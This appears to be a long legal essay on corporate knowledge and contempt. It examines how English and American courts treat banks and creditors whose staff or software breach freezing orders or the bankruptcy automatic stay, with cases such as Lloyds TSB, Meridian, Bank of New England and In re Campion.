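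McCombe held that the bank was in contempt even though it had acted "with the best possible motives" and had not interfered with justice. It had deliberately done something that might have interfered, and it "took the risk". By the hearing, the prosecutors were no longer asking for a penalty, and the practical dispute was over legal costs. McCombe imposed no penalty and made no order for costs.

The decision that moving the money was a breach is open to argument. Farrer, in *Hold it right there*, compares it with two earlier Court of Appeal decisions, *Law Society v Shanks* and *Bank Mellat v Kazmi*. They held that handing an asset to the respondent is not a breach unless the person handing it over has notice that the respondent will probably dispose of it in breach of the order. A leading textbook had inferred from them that a transaction which leaves the respondent holding the same asset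 is not a "dealing". McCombe's judgment mentions neither decision. However, he relied on the order identifying one account by number, and neither earlier case seems to have involved such an order.

### Fitting the cases together

*Z Bank* and *Lloyds TSB* are consistent with each other. Both banks knew of the order and deliberately did what it forbade, wrongly believing they were allowed to. Neither decision means that a bank is in contempt because one part of it failed to tell another about the order.

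They are harder to reconcile with the rule that a third party must intend to interfere with the administration of justice. In *Attorney General v Punch* (2002), Lord Hope called that intention "an essential ingredient", and the Court of Appeal restated the requirement in the VietJet case. A bank that honestly thinks an order does not apply to it seems to lack that intention, and Lloyds TSB was trying to help the court.

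One answer is to separate intention from motive. Lloyds TSB had good reasons for moving the money out of the named account, but it intended to move it, and the order prohibited this. The VietJet decision gives this argument some support because it treats an injunction as having no purpose beyond what its terms forbid. On that view, someone who knowingly does the forbidden act necessarily defeats the order's purpose. The weakness of this answer is that Lloyds TSB knew it was moving the money but did not think the order forbade it, so it did not set out to defeat the order even in this narrow sense.

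McCombe avoided the difficulty by treating a deliberate act that "might tend to interfere" with justice as enough. The prosecutors' barrister had proposed adding the word "tends" to the usual test. That wording, together with the statement that the bank "took the risk", brings the test close to recklessness, which Eveleigh had said was not enough. *Z Ltd* carries more weight because the Court of Appeal decided it, while *Lloyds TSB* is a High Court decision in which little depended on the finding of contempt. A bank could reasonably argue today that McCombe set the threshold too low.

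Under these cases, banks therefore face a clearer risk of contempt from errors of legal judgement than from failures in their computer systems. A bank that knows of an order and wrongly decides that a payment or transfer is harmless may be in contempt, although it can expect leniency if it acted in good faith and nobody lost money. A bank whose payment staff never heard of the order has a good defence under *Z Ltd*, even if better organisation would have saved the money. This can produce odd results, such as Lloyds TSB being in contempt after protecting £2 million when Barclays, which let £2.3 million go, probably was not.

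### How long a bank has to act

A bank needs time to block an account after a court order arrives by fax. Staff have to recognise the document as a court order, find the customer's accounts, work out what the order permits and stop payments through every channel the customer can use. English law sets no fixed period for this. In contempt proceedings the delay matters mainly as evidence of what the staff intended. An employee who is still looking for the account when a payment leaves is not wilfully helping the customer, but one who could have blocked the account at noon and waited until the customer's transfer had gone through at two may have been.

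American law has a more direct rule for cheques. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that the states have adopted, with variations, to govern commercial transactions. Section 4-303 deals with legal process, such as a creditor's attachment of an account, that reaches a bank while it is handling a cheque. The process comes too late if the bank's "reasonable time" to act on it runs out only after the bank has reached a defined stage in paying the cheque, such as handing over cash. In simplified form, the process is in time only if

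time of service + reasonable time to act ≤ time at which payment becomes final.

Section 4-303 does not cover wire transfers, which were closer to what Brightstar and Doveblue ordered. For those, section 4A-502 applies a similar test, which is whether the creditor served the process in time and in a way that gave the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on it before accepting the payment instruction.

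Under this approach, an English court would have found for the Commissioners over Brightstar if a reasonable time was at most about 1 hour 57 minutes, and over Doveblue if it was at most about 2 hours 22 minutes. Both orders specified the account, so Barclays did not need to search for it. Under the Code, what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a court would probably have heard evidence about how quickly other banks blocked accounts in 2001.

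The American rule also differs from the law of contempt because it determines whether the creditor's claim to the money takes priority over the payment. A bank that pays after it has had enough time to act may have to compensate the creditor from its own funds, without proof that it meant to obstruct the court. The Commissioners sought a broadly similar result through the law of negligence, and the Court of Appeal ruled in their favour. Mondaq (2005) described that ruling as exposing banks to liability if they failed to freeze funds "upon receipt" of an order. The House of Lords removed that liability before English courts had to decide how many minutes a careful bank should have to act.

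Where the order arrives can matter as much as when. Mondaq noted that Canada's Bank Act then required notice to the individual branch. This rule spares a large bank from tracing a customer through hundreds of branches after a single letter to its head office. It would have suited Faxpay poorly, because notice to the branch would not have reached the payment centre, which did not consult the branch.

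Courts may also have to decide whether a reasonable time includes delays built into the bank's own systems. Suppose a legal adviser reads an order within ten minutes and blocks the account in the branch's records five minutes later, but the payment centre updates its list of frozen customers only once a day. The bank could say that its staff did everything the system allowed. The claimant could reply that the bank chose to make payments fast and freezes slow, and should not benefit from that choice. This reply is persuasive when a court is deciding who should bear the loss, but weaker in contempt proceedings, because the bank may have chosen the daily update years earlier for reasons unrelated to court orders.

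Automated systems that deliver orders directly to banks, such as Brazil's Sisbajud, can shorten the early stages, and a bank that receives orders this way would find it harder to justify a two-hour delay. But even in 2001, Barclays may have had a quicker option than reprogramming Faxpay, which was to telephone the payment centre and ask it to hold all of Doveblue's payments until the change was complete. A temporary hold might have delayed a payment that the order allowed, but the Commissioners had promised the court that they would compensate third parties for losses caused by the order if the court told them to. If a bank's staff knew that a call would stop the money and decided not to make it, a court could more easily infer that they meant the payment to go through.

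## Whose knowledge is the company's

On one reading of the Brightstar payments, a legal adviser at Barclays knew about the freezing order, and an operator who had never heard of it released the money. Whether the law can combine the adviser's knowledge with the operator's act depends on attribution, the rules that decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. English judges have developed these rules for contempt mostly in cases where the order was against the organisation itself. Those cases are strict, but they leave open many of the questions that matter to a bank that only holds someone else's money.

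### Employees who disobeyed their employers

Several suppliers of ready-mixed concrete were barred from taking part in certain agreements restricting competition, either by orders of the Restrictive Practices Court or by undertakings they had given it (formal promises that a court enforces like orders). Some of their employees made such agreements anyway, against instructions. The Independent reported that two of the companies did not contest contempt charges in 1990, on their barrister's advice, and the court fined them. Two others fought the charges and won in the Court of Appeal, so the first two obtained permission to appeal late.

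The Law Gazette explained why the Court of Appeal had sided with the employers. In 1991 Lord Donaldson relied on three facts: the company had expressly forbidden the agreement, it had reasonable systems for checking on its staff, and the employee did not appear to outsiders to have authority to make the agreement. In 1993 Lord Justice Russell went further, holding that a company with a clear prohibition did not always need a compliance programme as well. Both judges assumed that a company could not be party to an agreement unless its board or senior managers had in some sense consented.

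In *Director General of Fair Trading v Pioneer Concrete (UK) Ltd* (1994), the House of Lords held that a company carries on business through its employees, so what they do in the course of their employment is what the company does. Only the consent of "the employees who could and did make the agreement effective" mattered. The employers' instructions and compliance programmes could reduce the fine but not prevent a finding of contempt.

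The Lords decided mainly on policy grounds. They wanted to deter agreements that Parliament considered harmful, and a company that could escape liability by pointing to its staff manual would have had little reason to check whether anyone followed it. They also relied on *Stancomb v Trowbridge Urban District Council* (1910), in which Mr Justice Warrington said that a council could not excuse a breach by showing that its employee had acted "through carelessness, neglect or even in dereliction of his duty".

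The rule can be hard on a company that has tried to comply. *Back Office Ltd v Percival & Ors* (Slade, 2013) concerned a payroll company, Liquidity, that had promised the court not to solicit 279 of a rival's clients until 5 March 2013. The day after making the promise, its directors called a staff meeting, handed out the list and explained the restriction. Seven months later, a salesman on commission telephoned one of the listed clients and left a voicemail for another, asking for their business. Slade was not satisfied that the directors had failed to take reasonable steps, so they were not in contempt. Liquidity's barrister argued that the company should have the same defence, but its liability was strict, according to *Corporate liability for contempt alerter* (Henderson Chambers, 2014). The barrister on the other side was from Henderson Chambers.

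Directors are liable only for their own fault. Under *Attorney-General for Tuvalu v Philatelic Distribution Corporation Ltd* (1990), a director who knows of an order against the company must take reasonable steps to see that the company obeys it, and is in contempt only if they wilfully fail to do so. An individual who owns a business also has more protection than a company. They are liable for an employee's breach only if they authorised it, or if it was foreseeable and they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. One justification for the difference is that an individual can obey an order personally, whereas a company can obey only through its staff.

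### Lord Hoffmann's method

In the concrete case, the Lords were mainly concerned with whose acts counted as the company's. Seven months later, in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), Lord Hoffmann considered whose knowledge counted. He was sitting in the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from New Zealand.

In 1990 a group of investors tried to take over Euro-National, a New Zealand company with a lot of cash. They planned to pay for the shares with Euro-National's own money, but needed a loan until they controlled the company. Two of them, Koo and Ng, were the chief investment officer and a senior portfolio manager at Meridian, an investment manager in Hong Kong. Koo and Ng improperly used funds under Meridian's management to buy a 49 per cent holding for NZ$18.2 million. The scheme collapsed when Euro-National's independent directors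 put conditions on the use of its cash.

Meridian had briefly become a substantial shareholder. New Zealand law required substantial shareholders to give notice as soon as they knew of their holding, and Meridian gave none. Its managing director and board did not know about the shares. The New Zealand Court of Appeal held that Koo's knowledge was Meridian's because he was its "directing mind and will", an older test's term for the person who is in effect the company.

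Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result but thought the court did not need to give Koo that status. He wrote that there is "no such thing as the company as such", only rules that count certain people's acts as the company's. A judge starts with the company's constitution and company law, under which, for example, a valid board resolution is a decision of the company. The judge then applies the ordinary law of agency, which makes a company responsible for much of what its staff do on its behalf. These general rules are usually enough. If they would defeat a law that Parliament meant to apply to companies, the judge must interpret that law to decide whose act, knowledge or state of mind was meant to count as the company's.

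The law in *Meridian* required prompt disclosure of shareholdings. If only the board's knowledge had counted, a company could have delayed disclosure for as long as its board ignored what its fund managers were buying. The Privy Council therefore held that a company knew of its holding when the person who had acquired the shares with its authority knew. That person was Koo, and his seniority did not matter.

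Under the decision, an employee's knowledge counts as the company's only if the proper interpretation of the particular law requires it, so the same employee's knowledge might count under one law and not another. Lord Hoffmann did not have to combine what different people knew, because Koo both arranged the purchase and knew about it.

### The missing police video

The Court of Appeal recently applied the strict approach to a police force. Northamptonshire officers arrested Nadine Buzzard-Quashie on 3 September 2021. She complained that they had thrown her to the ground and pushed her face into stinging nettles. Three days later a sergeant described footage of the arrest to her by phone while watching it, and she asked the force to keep it. The prosecution was soon dropped. The force did not give her all the officers' body-worn camera footage, even after the data protection regulator intervened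 in April 2022.

She sued, and on 25 April 2023 a judge ordered the chief constable to disclose all the footage within 28 days. If any was unavailable, an officer of at least the rank of inspector had to explain why in a statement. The force sent her a disc that she could not open, and it sent no statement. A civilian data protection officer provided a statement in November 2023, about six months late. At a hearing that month, the force's barrister told the judge that the force had disclosed everything, and its witnesses continued to say so until October 2025.

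They were wrong. Her lawyers asked for the system's audit logs and worked through 1,200 pages of them, and the force eventually found five more clips, one 20 minutes long. Staff had saved some footage under the wrong incident number, and nobody had searched under the arresting officers' names. The logs also showed that at least one witness had watched a clip a few days before signing a statement that it did not exist.

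A county court judge dismissed the contempt application in April 2024. She thought the police force's response was "woefully inadequate", but found that it had not deliberately defied the order and that the chief constable was not personally involved. Fraser (2025), in *Nadine Buzzard-Quashie v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire*, explained on 11 November 2025 why the Court of Appeal had reversed her decision. The claimant must prove that the defendant had notice of the order, intended the act or omission that broke it, and knew the facts that made it a breach, but does not have to prove that the breach was "wilful, deliberate or contumelious".

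Fraser's wording is slightly inconsistent. When he restates the test, he asks whether the defendant knew that the conduct "would be a breach of the order", which requires more than knowing the facts. But he also holds that a defendant's own understanding of the order is irrelevant, so he probably did not mean to add a requirement.

Fraser also held that the chief constable answers for the whole force. By statute the office is a "corporation sole", a legal person made up of a single post, and the force's officers and civilian staff work under its direction and control. The county court judge should therefore not have asked what the chief constable had personally done. The holder of the post had changed in October 2023, after the original deadline. Fraser relied on *M v Home Office* (1994), in which the House of Lords held that a minister could be in contempt in an official capacity for what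 the department had done.

On 20 November, in a second judgment, *Nadine Buzzard-Quashie v Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police* (2025), Fraser fined the chief constable £50,000. By then the force had missed a deadline set by the Court of Appeal itself. Fraser would have considered prison justified for a private individual who behaved this way. But he described the chief constable as "vicariously responsible" for the force and its legal department, and thought it wrong to imprison someone who had personally done little of what was at fault.

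Many people in the force knew different parts of the truth, but Fraser did not have to add their knowledge together. The force had notice of the order, which required a statement from an inspector, and it chose to put forward a civilian's statement, months late. That was a breach whether or not anyone knew about the missing clips.

### Why these cases do not settle the position of a bank

Fraser discussed an earlier case in which one department knew of a promise to the court and another broke it. In *Bempoa v Southwark* (2002), a London council's solicitor promised the court that the council would not evict a tenant, and six days later the council evicted her. The council blamed "administrative oversight". Mr Justice Munby accepted that the eviction was neither wilful nor malicious, but he found the council in contempt because its system was so defective that it amounted to "heedless indifference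 and recklessness". He imposed no penalty, although the housing department had refused to reinstate the tenant when the solicitor advised it to.

The result would probably be different if a bank with a similar system paid out a customer's frozen money. The council had made the promise itself, so it had to organise its staff to keep it, and the solicitor's failure to alert the housing department was no defence. A bank holding a customer's money has made no such promise and is not the respondent. Under *Z Ltd*, it would ordinarily not be in contempt even if it had been reckless.

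Fraser was describing a respondent's contempt when he said that contempt does not require an intention to interfere with justice, though a claimant might quote the statement against an outsider. He also set out the standard warning to outsiders, but only while discussing whether an order must carry a warning.

The concrete case has the same limit. The Law Gazette pointed out that the line of authority behind it concerns injunctions against corporations, not their liability more generally. Under that authority, an employee's act counts as the company's act, which is nearly all a claimant needs to prove against a respondent. A claimant against a bank must also prove a state of mind, and so must identify the person who had it.

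### Adding up what employees know

American courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing everything its employees know between them. The best-known example is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987), a decision of the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984 a customer, James McDonough, made 31 withdrawals above that amount by handing one teller two to four cheques at a time, each for less than $10,000. The bank filed no reports until May 1985, after a grand jury demanded its records.

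Failing to file was a crime only if the bank did it "willfully", which meant it had to know about the reporting requirement. The trial judge told the jury to look at the bank as an institution, because "its knowledge is the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If one employee knew one part of the requirement, another knew a second part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two former head tellers.

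On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction allowed a jury to convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". Bownes disagreed. Large companies divide their work, and the relevant information, into small parts, and he thought they should not be able to use that division to plead ignorance.

The decision is narrower than the instruction suggests, because the jury could not convict on combined knowledge alone. It also had to find either that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its obligations. There was evidence of both. A teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff suspected that he was a bookmaker, and an internal memo had told branch managers and head tellers to report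 multiple transactions totalling more than $10,000 in a day. The appeals court could therefore point to individuals who knew, although the acquittals make it impossible to say which of the two findings the jury made.

According to *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis 2019), most federal appeals courts have not followed this approach and require the prosecution to find one employee who had all the necessary knowledge. Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks both rules are wrong. The single-employee rule rewards companies for keeping information scattered. His example is a gas pipeline that explodes because its operators ignored safety standards. If the office staff knew the standards and the field staff knew how the pipeline was running, but nobody knew both, then under this rule the company did not "knowingly" break the law. The result is the same whether the two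 groups failed to communicate because of an undetectable technical fault, because managers thought a reporting system was too expensive, or because an executive had deliberately cut them off from each other.

Collective knowledge has the opposite fault, because under it a company that was only careless can be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. Diamantis compares it to handing someone $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 and asking whether they have at least five dollars. They have all the information they need, but they don't know the total is $4.94 until they add it up. A company that holds a court order in one department and a payment instruction in another may likewise have all the information without knowing that the order forbids the payment.

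He proposes asking how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and whether similar companies would have managed it. This seems a sensible way to decide which companies deserve blame, and it would distinguish a bank that ignored an order naming an account number from one that had to search for a common surname. But it is close to a test of reasonable care, so an English judge could not easily use it to find a third party in contempt.

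### The compliance officer and the clerk

Suppose a court freezes Hale's assets up to £500,000. A, a compliance officer at his bank, reads the order at 10.00. At 10.40, before A has told anyone about it, a payments clerk, B, releases £300,000 from Hale's account to a company abroad. B has not heard of the order, and the payment breaches it.

If the order had instead forbidden the bank itself to make this payment, the bank would be in contempt, because B intended to release the money and, under the concrete case, B's act is the bank's. A's slowness and the bank's instruction to its clerks to check for orders would matter only to the penalty.

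Because the bank is only a third party, the claimant needs a rule that makes A's knowledge the bank's. Lord Hoffmann's method offers some support for one. If only the directors' knowledge counted, freezing orders would rarely affect a large bank, because directors seldom see them. A bank could protect itself by keeping its clerks uninformed if only the clerk's knowledge counted. The bank employs A to receive orders, so it makes sense to say that the bank knew of this one at 10.00.

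The bank could reply that, under *Meridian*, B's knowledge is what matters, because the knowledge that counted there belonged to the person who carried out the transaction. Here that person was B, who knew nothing. The bank could add that the law in *Meridian* required a company to disclose what it knew, whereas contempt by a third party concerns deliberately helping someone to defeat a court order. A court could accept that the bank "knew" through A and still ask who decided to help Hale.

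The claimant's case is weakest on intention. A judge can normally infer that someone who knows of an order and pays the money anyway intends the order to fail, because that person has chosen between obeying and paying. Neither A nor B made that choice. Adding A's knowledge to B's act gives the bank knowledge of the order and responsibility for the payment, but not an intention that nobody had. The American jury also had to find wilfulness separately, so collective knowledge would not have supplied the missing intention there either. On these facts the bank should not be in contempt in England.

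The answer changes if A sees at 10.15 that Hale's payment is due at 10.40 and says nothing because Hale is a valuable customer. A then knows about both the order and the payment, and has decided to let the payment go through. The claimant can rely on A's state of mind alone, and B's innocence does not protect the bank.

The case is harder to classify if a manager, C, arranged a year earlier for payments staff never to hear about freezing orders, so that good customers would not suffer delays. C does not know about Hale's order. Ordinary wilful blindness does not quite fit, because C kept other people ignorant rather than avoiding the knowledge personally. Diamantis makes the same criticism of the American single-employee rule. An English court might still infer that C intended orders of this kind to fail, or find the stubborn indifference that Eveleigh thought could amount to contempt. The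 claimant would need evidence of why C made the arrangement, since a bank might also separate the two teams for confidentiality or cost.

A claimant seeking civil contempt in an American federal court would start from Rule 65, which requires "actual notice". Bownes restated the ordinary American rule that what employees learn within the scope of their jobs counts as the company's knowledge. Under that rule, A's reading of the order would probably give the bank notice at 10.00. The claimant would still have to show that the bank acted "in active concert or participation" with Hale, which is difficult when a clerk has only processed a routine transfer.

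## In re Campion: the notice was in the database

American bankruptcy courts have decided many cases about companies that had notice of a legal bar but did not pass it on to their software. When someone files for bankruptcy, the law immediately forbids creditors to keep collecting old debts. Many creditors use programs that print bills, dial phone numbers and pick accounts for legal action. If staff record a bankruptcy in the wrong place, the program keeps trying to collect. Creditors have often blamed the computer, and most courts have rejected that defence.

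### The automatic stay

Lawyers call the bar on collection the automatic stay. Section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code imposes it on everyone as soon as the debtor files, without a judge's order. It gives the debtor a rest from creditors and stops them from racing each other for whatever is left.

In *In re Jove Engineering, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (Smith, 1996), the federal appeals court in Atlanta called the stay "essentially a court-ordered injunction", which a court can enforce through contempt. But a judge decides whether to grant an injunction and writes its terms to fit the case, whereas Congress wrote the terms of the stay, which apply in every bankruptcy. A court enforcing an injunction has to ask whether that particular order was lawful and clear, while for the stay the answers are the same in every case.

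The usual remedy is also different. Under section 362(k), numbered 362(h) in older cases, an individual injured by a "willful" violation recovers damages, including legal fees, and sometimes punitive damages. A violation is willful if the creditor knew of the stay and intended the act that violated it, even if the creditor did not mean to violate the stay. The debtor need only prove the case on the balance of probabilities.

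The fees help explain why there are so many decisions, because a debtor who has lost almost nothing can still find a lawyer. One South Carolina lawyer filed more than a hundred of these actions in 30 years, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina's *James Defeo, Jr. v. Winyah Surgical Specialists, P.A* (2022). The court had earlier found that he tended to sue over minor letters, apparently in large part to generate fees.

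### Mike and Michael

Associated Credit Services, a debt collector, was trying to recover a debt from "Mike P. Campion" of Spokane, Washington. In 1999 Michael P. Campion filed for bankruptcy and listed the company as a creditor. The company received notice of the bankruptcy, put it in its Mike P. Campion file and filed a claim for the money Mike owed, so somebody there had evidently worked out that Mike and Michael were the same man.

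Another creditor's debt then came to Associated Credit for collection, this time in the name of Michael P. Campion. The company's software was supposed to check new accounts against the bankruptcy notices on file. It treated two people as the same only if

surname A = surname B, and first three letters of first name A = first three letters of first name B.

The table applies this rule to the file that held the notice. Mikaela is an invented name.

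| Name on the new account | Surname | First three letters | Linked to "Mike P. Campion"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike P. Campion | Campion | MIK | Yes |
| Michael P. Campion | Campion | MIC | No |
| Mikaela Campion | Campion | MIK | Yes |

The program missed the debtor because of a one-letter difference, and the same rule would have linked his file to a stranger. It ignored the middle initial and the city, both of which matched. A looser rule would have found him but produced more false matches for staff to check. Banks face the same trade-off when they screen customers against sanctions lists. The program reported no bankruptcy, and Associated Credit began proceedings to take money from Campion's pay through his employer, known as wage garnishment.

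Campion sued. He put his damages at $250, and the company formally offered to accept a judgment for $251. He took the offer and then asked for his legal fees. The bankruptcy court awarded $4,140. On a first appeal, the district court held that the $251 did not include fees, but that fees required a willful violation, which the company had not admitted. The case went back to the bankruptcy judge, who found the violation willful and raised the fees to $6,735 to cover the extra work. The company appealed again, to a panel of three bankruptcy judges.

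### Forgetting is not a defence

Klein (2003) began *Associated Credit Services, Inc. v. Michael P. Campion* with the sentence "This is the case of the willful computer." Associated Credit admitted that it had meant to garnish the wages, but argued that it had made a mistake of fact because it had not known that Michael Campion was the bankrupt Mike Campion. It also blamed Campion for using two names.

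The panel upheld the award. The company had already treated the two names as one person when it filed the notice and made its claim, so it had known about the bankruptcy and later forgotten. In Klein's words, once a creditor knows of the stay, "forgetting about it does not erase the knowledge". The panel also saw "no difference as a practical matter" between a program that does its job badly and a clerk who does, and the employer bears the risk in either case.

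Associated Credit objected that this was strict liability. The panel disagreed because the creditor must still know of the stay. Once it knows, it bears the risk that any intentional act will turn out to violate the stay. Good intentions can reduce the damages, but they did not help here because the company had conceded the $251 and had run up most of the fees through its own litigation choices.

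The panel relied on the fact that a person at Associated Credit had handled the notice and connected it with an account, so the decision does not hold that a company knows whatever is in its database. If an electronic feed had delivered the notice straight into a file that nobody opened, the company could have argued that it never knew of the notice and so could not have forgotten it. The company would still have had difficulty, because the panel put the risk of "internal disorder" on the creditor, but the panel would have needed another reason to find that the company had ever known.

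The comparison with a clerk explains why a company cannot avoid liability by blaming a machine instead of an employee, but not why the company should be liable when the clerk's mistake was innocent. It is liable in that case because "willful" has a broad meaning in bankruptcy law, and it would not be under a law that required someone to intend the violation.

Other creditors have cited similar matching failures in their defense. North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2012) reported a case in which creditors had apparently misspelled a debtor's name in their software, found no bankruptcy record and continued collecting. They had a letter from the bankruptcy trustee with the correct spelling, and notes in their own file about the need to fix the error. The court found a willful violation.

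In *In re James Byron Kelley and Christiana Fayth Kelley* (2019), the home security company Vivint argued that it could not easily have connected two customers' Utah address with the Texas address they had given when they signed up, because it had more than a million customers. It received about 1,500 bankruptcy notices a year. The judge, in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah, called the defence frivolous. A creditor that receives a notice must make some effort to identify the debtor, and Vivint had matched the account to the Utah address when it sent the debt to a collection agency. The same kind of comparison would be useful evidence against any company that easily identifies a customer to collect a debt but fails to do so when it receives a court order.

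### Staff who tried to stop the software

The surgical practice in the Defeo case had done more than Associated Credit to prevent a violation. James Defeo had left the practice off his list of creditors by mistake, so on 4 December 2020 his lawyer phoned the practice to say that Defeo was bankrupt. That afternoon someone typed a note in his medical chart saying not to send more bills. The office manager opened the chart and ticked two boxes, "Don't Send Statements" and "Exclude From Collections". The settings apparently did not save. The practice's billing company got its information from the same computer system, and in February Defeo received an invoice for $910.

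The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina believed the manager when she said she had not meant to bill him, but it found the violation willful because the practice had deliberately relied on the software to send invoices. Once the practice had notice, it had to show that it had taken effective steps to prevent violations. Three more documents about the bankruptcy had arrived in December and one in January, but nobody had responded by checking that the boxes were still ticked.

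Under this decision, entering the right instruction is not enough if nobody checks that the system has kept it. Defeo asked for about $17,500 in fees, but the court awarded only $2,515.45 plus $16.76 for mileage, partly because his lawyers kept litigating after the practice had stopped billing and tried to settle.

The same court applied the rule again in May 2026. A landlord's employee was training on new property-management software when she accidentally sent notices to vacate to every tenant, including two who were bankrupt. The system sent those two a second notice five days later. *In re Martisha Unique Jennings and Markeia Louisa Jennings* (Gasparini, 2026) held that the violation was willful but awarded nothing because the tenants, who had no car, did not come to the hearing to prove any loss.

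In *In re William James Frazer* (2019), a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee, a mortgage company's staff blocked Frazer's phone number on the wrong account. The company, Carrington, began making automated collection calls to his home in September 2018, while he was bankrupt. He told its staff about the bankruptcy when he got through to them. His lawyer wrote to Carrington in October, and Carrington's lawyer replied that the company had removed Frazer's number from the dialler. The calls continued, including six in the eight days after that reply.

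Carrington had removed Frazer's phone number from his own account, but the number was also listed on the account of his stepdaughter and her husband, and the system was calling about their loan. Frazer did not owe anything on that loan, so Carrington argued that it had not tried to collect a debt from him. The court held that once Frazer complained, Carrington had to find out why the calls were continuing. A search for his number would have taken between 30 seconds and an hour, but nobody ran one until he asked the court to find the company in contempt.

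That court expressly avoided relying on strict liability. It treated at least the calls after the lawyer's second complaint, on 26 October, as willful because Carrington's failure to investigate was unreasonable. Frazer recovered his travel costs and legal fees but no punitive damages, because the other account was genuine and a Carrington manager with about ten years' experience had never seen the problem. Of the decisions against creditors, this one depends least on the special meaning of "willful", because the result would have been the same if the court had asked only whether the company behaved sensibly after a warning.

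### Courts that excused the error

Some courts have accepted that a computer error can be innocent. In the best-known decision, John and Michelle Hamrick owed money to the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, a federal agency. The agency had put a bankruptcy code on their account to stop demand letters. But the bankruptcy trustee sent their payments to the wrong zip code, so the payments went through a different system. There, a new clerk opened the account to credit one of them. The clerk had no training in bankruptcy, did not recognise the code and failed to switch off the automatic letter, so the computer sent the Hamricks a demand.

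In *Hamrick v. United States Ex Rel. Defense Finance & Accounting Service* (1994), Voorhees reversed an award against the agency. He took "willful" to mean deliberate, and the clerk had made a mistake. The agency had a mechanism that would normally have worked. It had apologised for an earlier round of demands, and this isolated failure came about a year after them. There was no evidence that the letter had harmed the Hamricks or even bothered them. Voorhees thought that treating every such mistake as willful would create strict liability and a "windfall for debtors' attorneys".

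*Automatically Violating the Stay* (Ciccone, 1997), a survey of the disagreement, describes other courts that reached similar results. One excused a bank that had failed to cancel an automatic debit. Another held that forgetfulness was not willful, the opposite of what the Campion panel later decided. In 2003 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina followed *Hamrick* in requiring both a willful violation and an injury, and remarked that the stay does not protect debtors from every aggravation of daily life.

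Even the courts that excused errors had limits. Voorhees distinguished an earlier case in which a tax authority was warned but kept sending computer-generated demands because nobody had found and flagged the debtor's file. The judge in that case called this "reckless disregard" of the stay. On that approach, the agency in *Hamrick* was excused because it had a working safeguard and one employee got past it.

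The Defeo court counted *Hamrick* among the minority. The majority view seems better on who should pay for a mistake, because the creditor, not the debtor, chose the software and can test and correct it. *Hamrick* is more persuasive on the meaning of "willful", since people do not ordinarily use that word for an accident. The concern in *Hamrick* about lawyers' fees was also reasonable, although the Defeo court addressed it by cutting the fees while still finding a violation.

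### Notice sent to the wrong desk

Large creditors, by contrast, complained that debtors sent notices to any address they could find. In 2005 Congress added subsections (e) to (g) to section 342 of the Bankruptcy Code, according to the U.S. Code. A creditor can now file an address for notices in a single case. It can also file one for all bankruptcy courts to use, as described in *Amendments to 11 U.S.C. § 342* from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania.

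Under section 342(g), a notice from the debtor or the court that does not comply with these rules takes effect only when someone brings it to the creditor's attention. If the creditor has designated a person or department to receive bankruptcy notices and has reasonable procedures for getting notices there, a misdirected notice does not count until that person or department receives it. The court cannot impose a monetary penalty for anything the creditor did before the notice took effect.

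Suppose a debtor sends a notice to a bank's local branch instead of the address the bank has filed. The notice arrives on Monday, and the branch forwards it to the bank's bankruptcy department, which receives it on Thursday. The bank pays no penalty for a collection letter it sends on Tuesday, even if the branch manager has read the notice, but it may have to pay a penalty for a letter it sends on Friday.

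Section 342(g) is unusually direct about whose knowledge counts as a company's. Under the ordinary American rule, the branch manager's reading would have given the company notice on Monday. The section lets the company choose in advance whose knowledge counts, but only if it has a reasonable system for getting notices to those people.

United Technologies tried to use the provision without such a system. Its bills gave a Chicago address for payments and warned that it would discard any correspondence sent with a payment. The court's clerk sent a notice of Robert Harvey's bankruptcy to that address, and his lawyer wrote there twice about it. The company kept billing him, then argued that only its registered agent in Maine, which accepted lawsuits on its behalf, could receive bankruptcy notices.

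In *Robert Paul Harvey v. United Technologies*, a judge of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Maine said that section 342(g) gives a creditor time to pass a notice to the right people, but does not let the creditor throw it away. The judge said that appointing an agent for lawsuits was not the same as designating someone to deal with bankruptcies. The judge compared the company, which had discarded its post, to a child who puts his fingers in his ears and hums while being told off, and said it could hardly claim to have reasonable procedures for forwarding that post.

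Section 342(g) would not have protected Associated Credit, even if it had been in force, because the notice had reached people who understood it well enough to file a claim. The failure came later, when the software could not find the notice again. Another part of section 342 might have been more useful, because it requires a notice from the debtor to include the last four digits of the debtor's taxpayer number. Those digits would give a program something better to compare than three letters of a first name.

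Freezing orders have no equivalent rule. A bank can publish an address for them, but it cannot insist that an order read by a branch manager has no effect until the legal department receives it. A similar rule might be fair, giving the bank a short period of protection in return for a reliable way of passing orders on. But it would suit freezing orders less well than bankruptcy notices, because a creditor can apologise for a letter and withdraw it, while three days is more than enough time to empty an account.

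### From damages to contempt

These decisions mostly concern compensation, but a few involve contempt. In *In re Vivian* (Cristol, 1992), a bank's computer kept sending letters to a couple after a court had discharged their debts. The judge accepted that no human at the bank had meant to disobey. He therefore held the computer in contempt and fined it 50 megabytes of hard drive memory and 10 megabytes of random access memory. The order was a joke, but it illustrates a real difficulty: a court that looks for a person who defied it may find nobody to punish.

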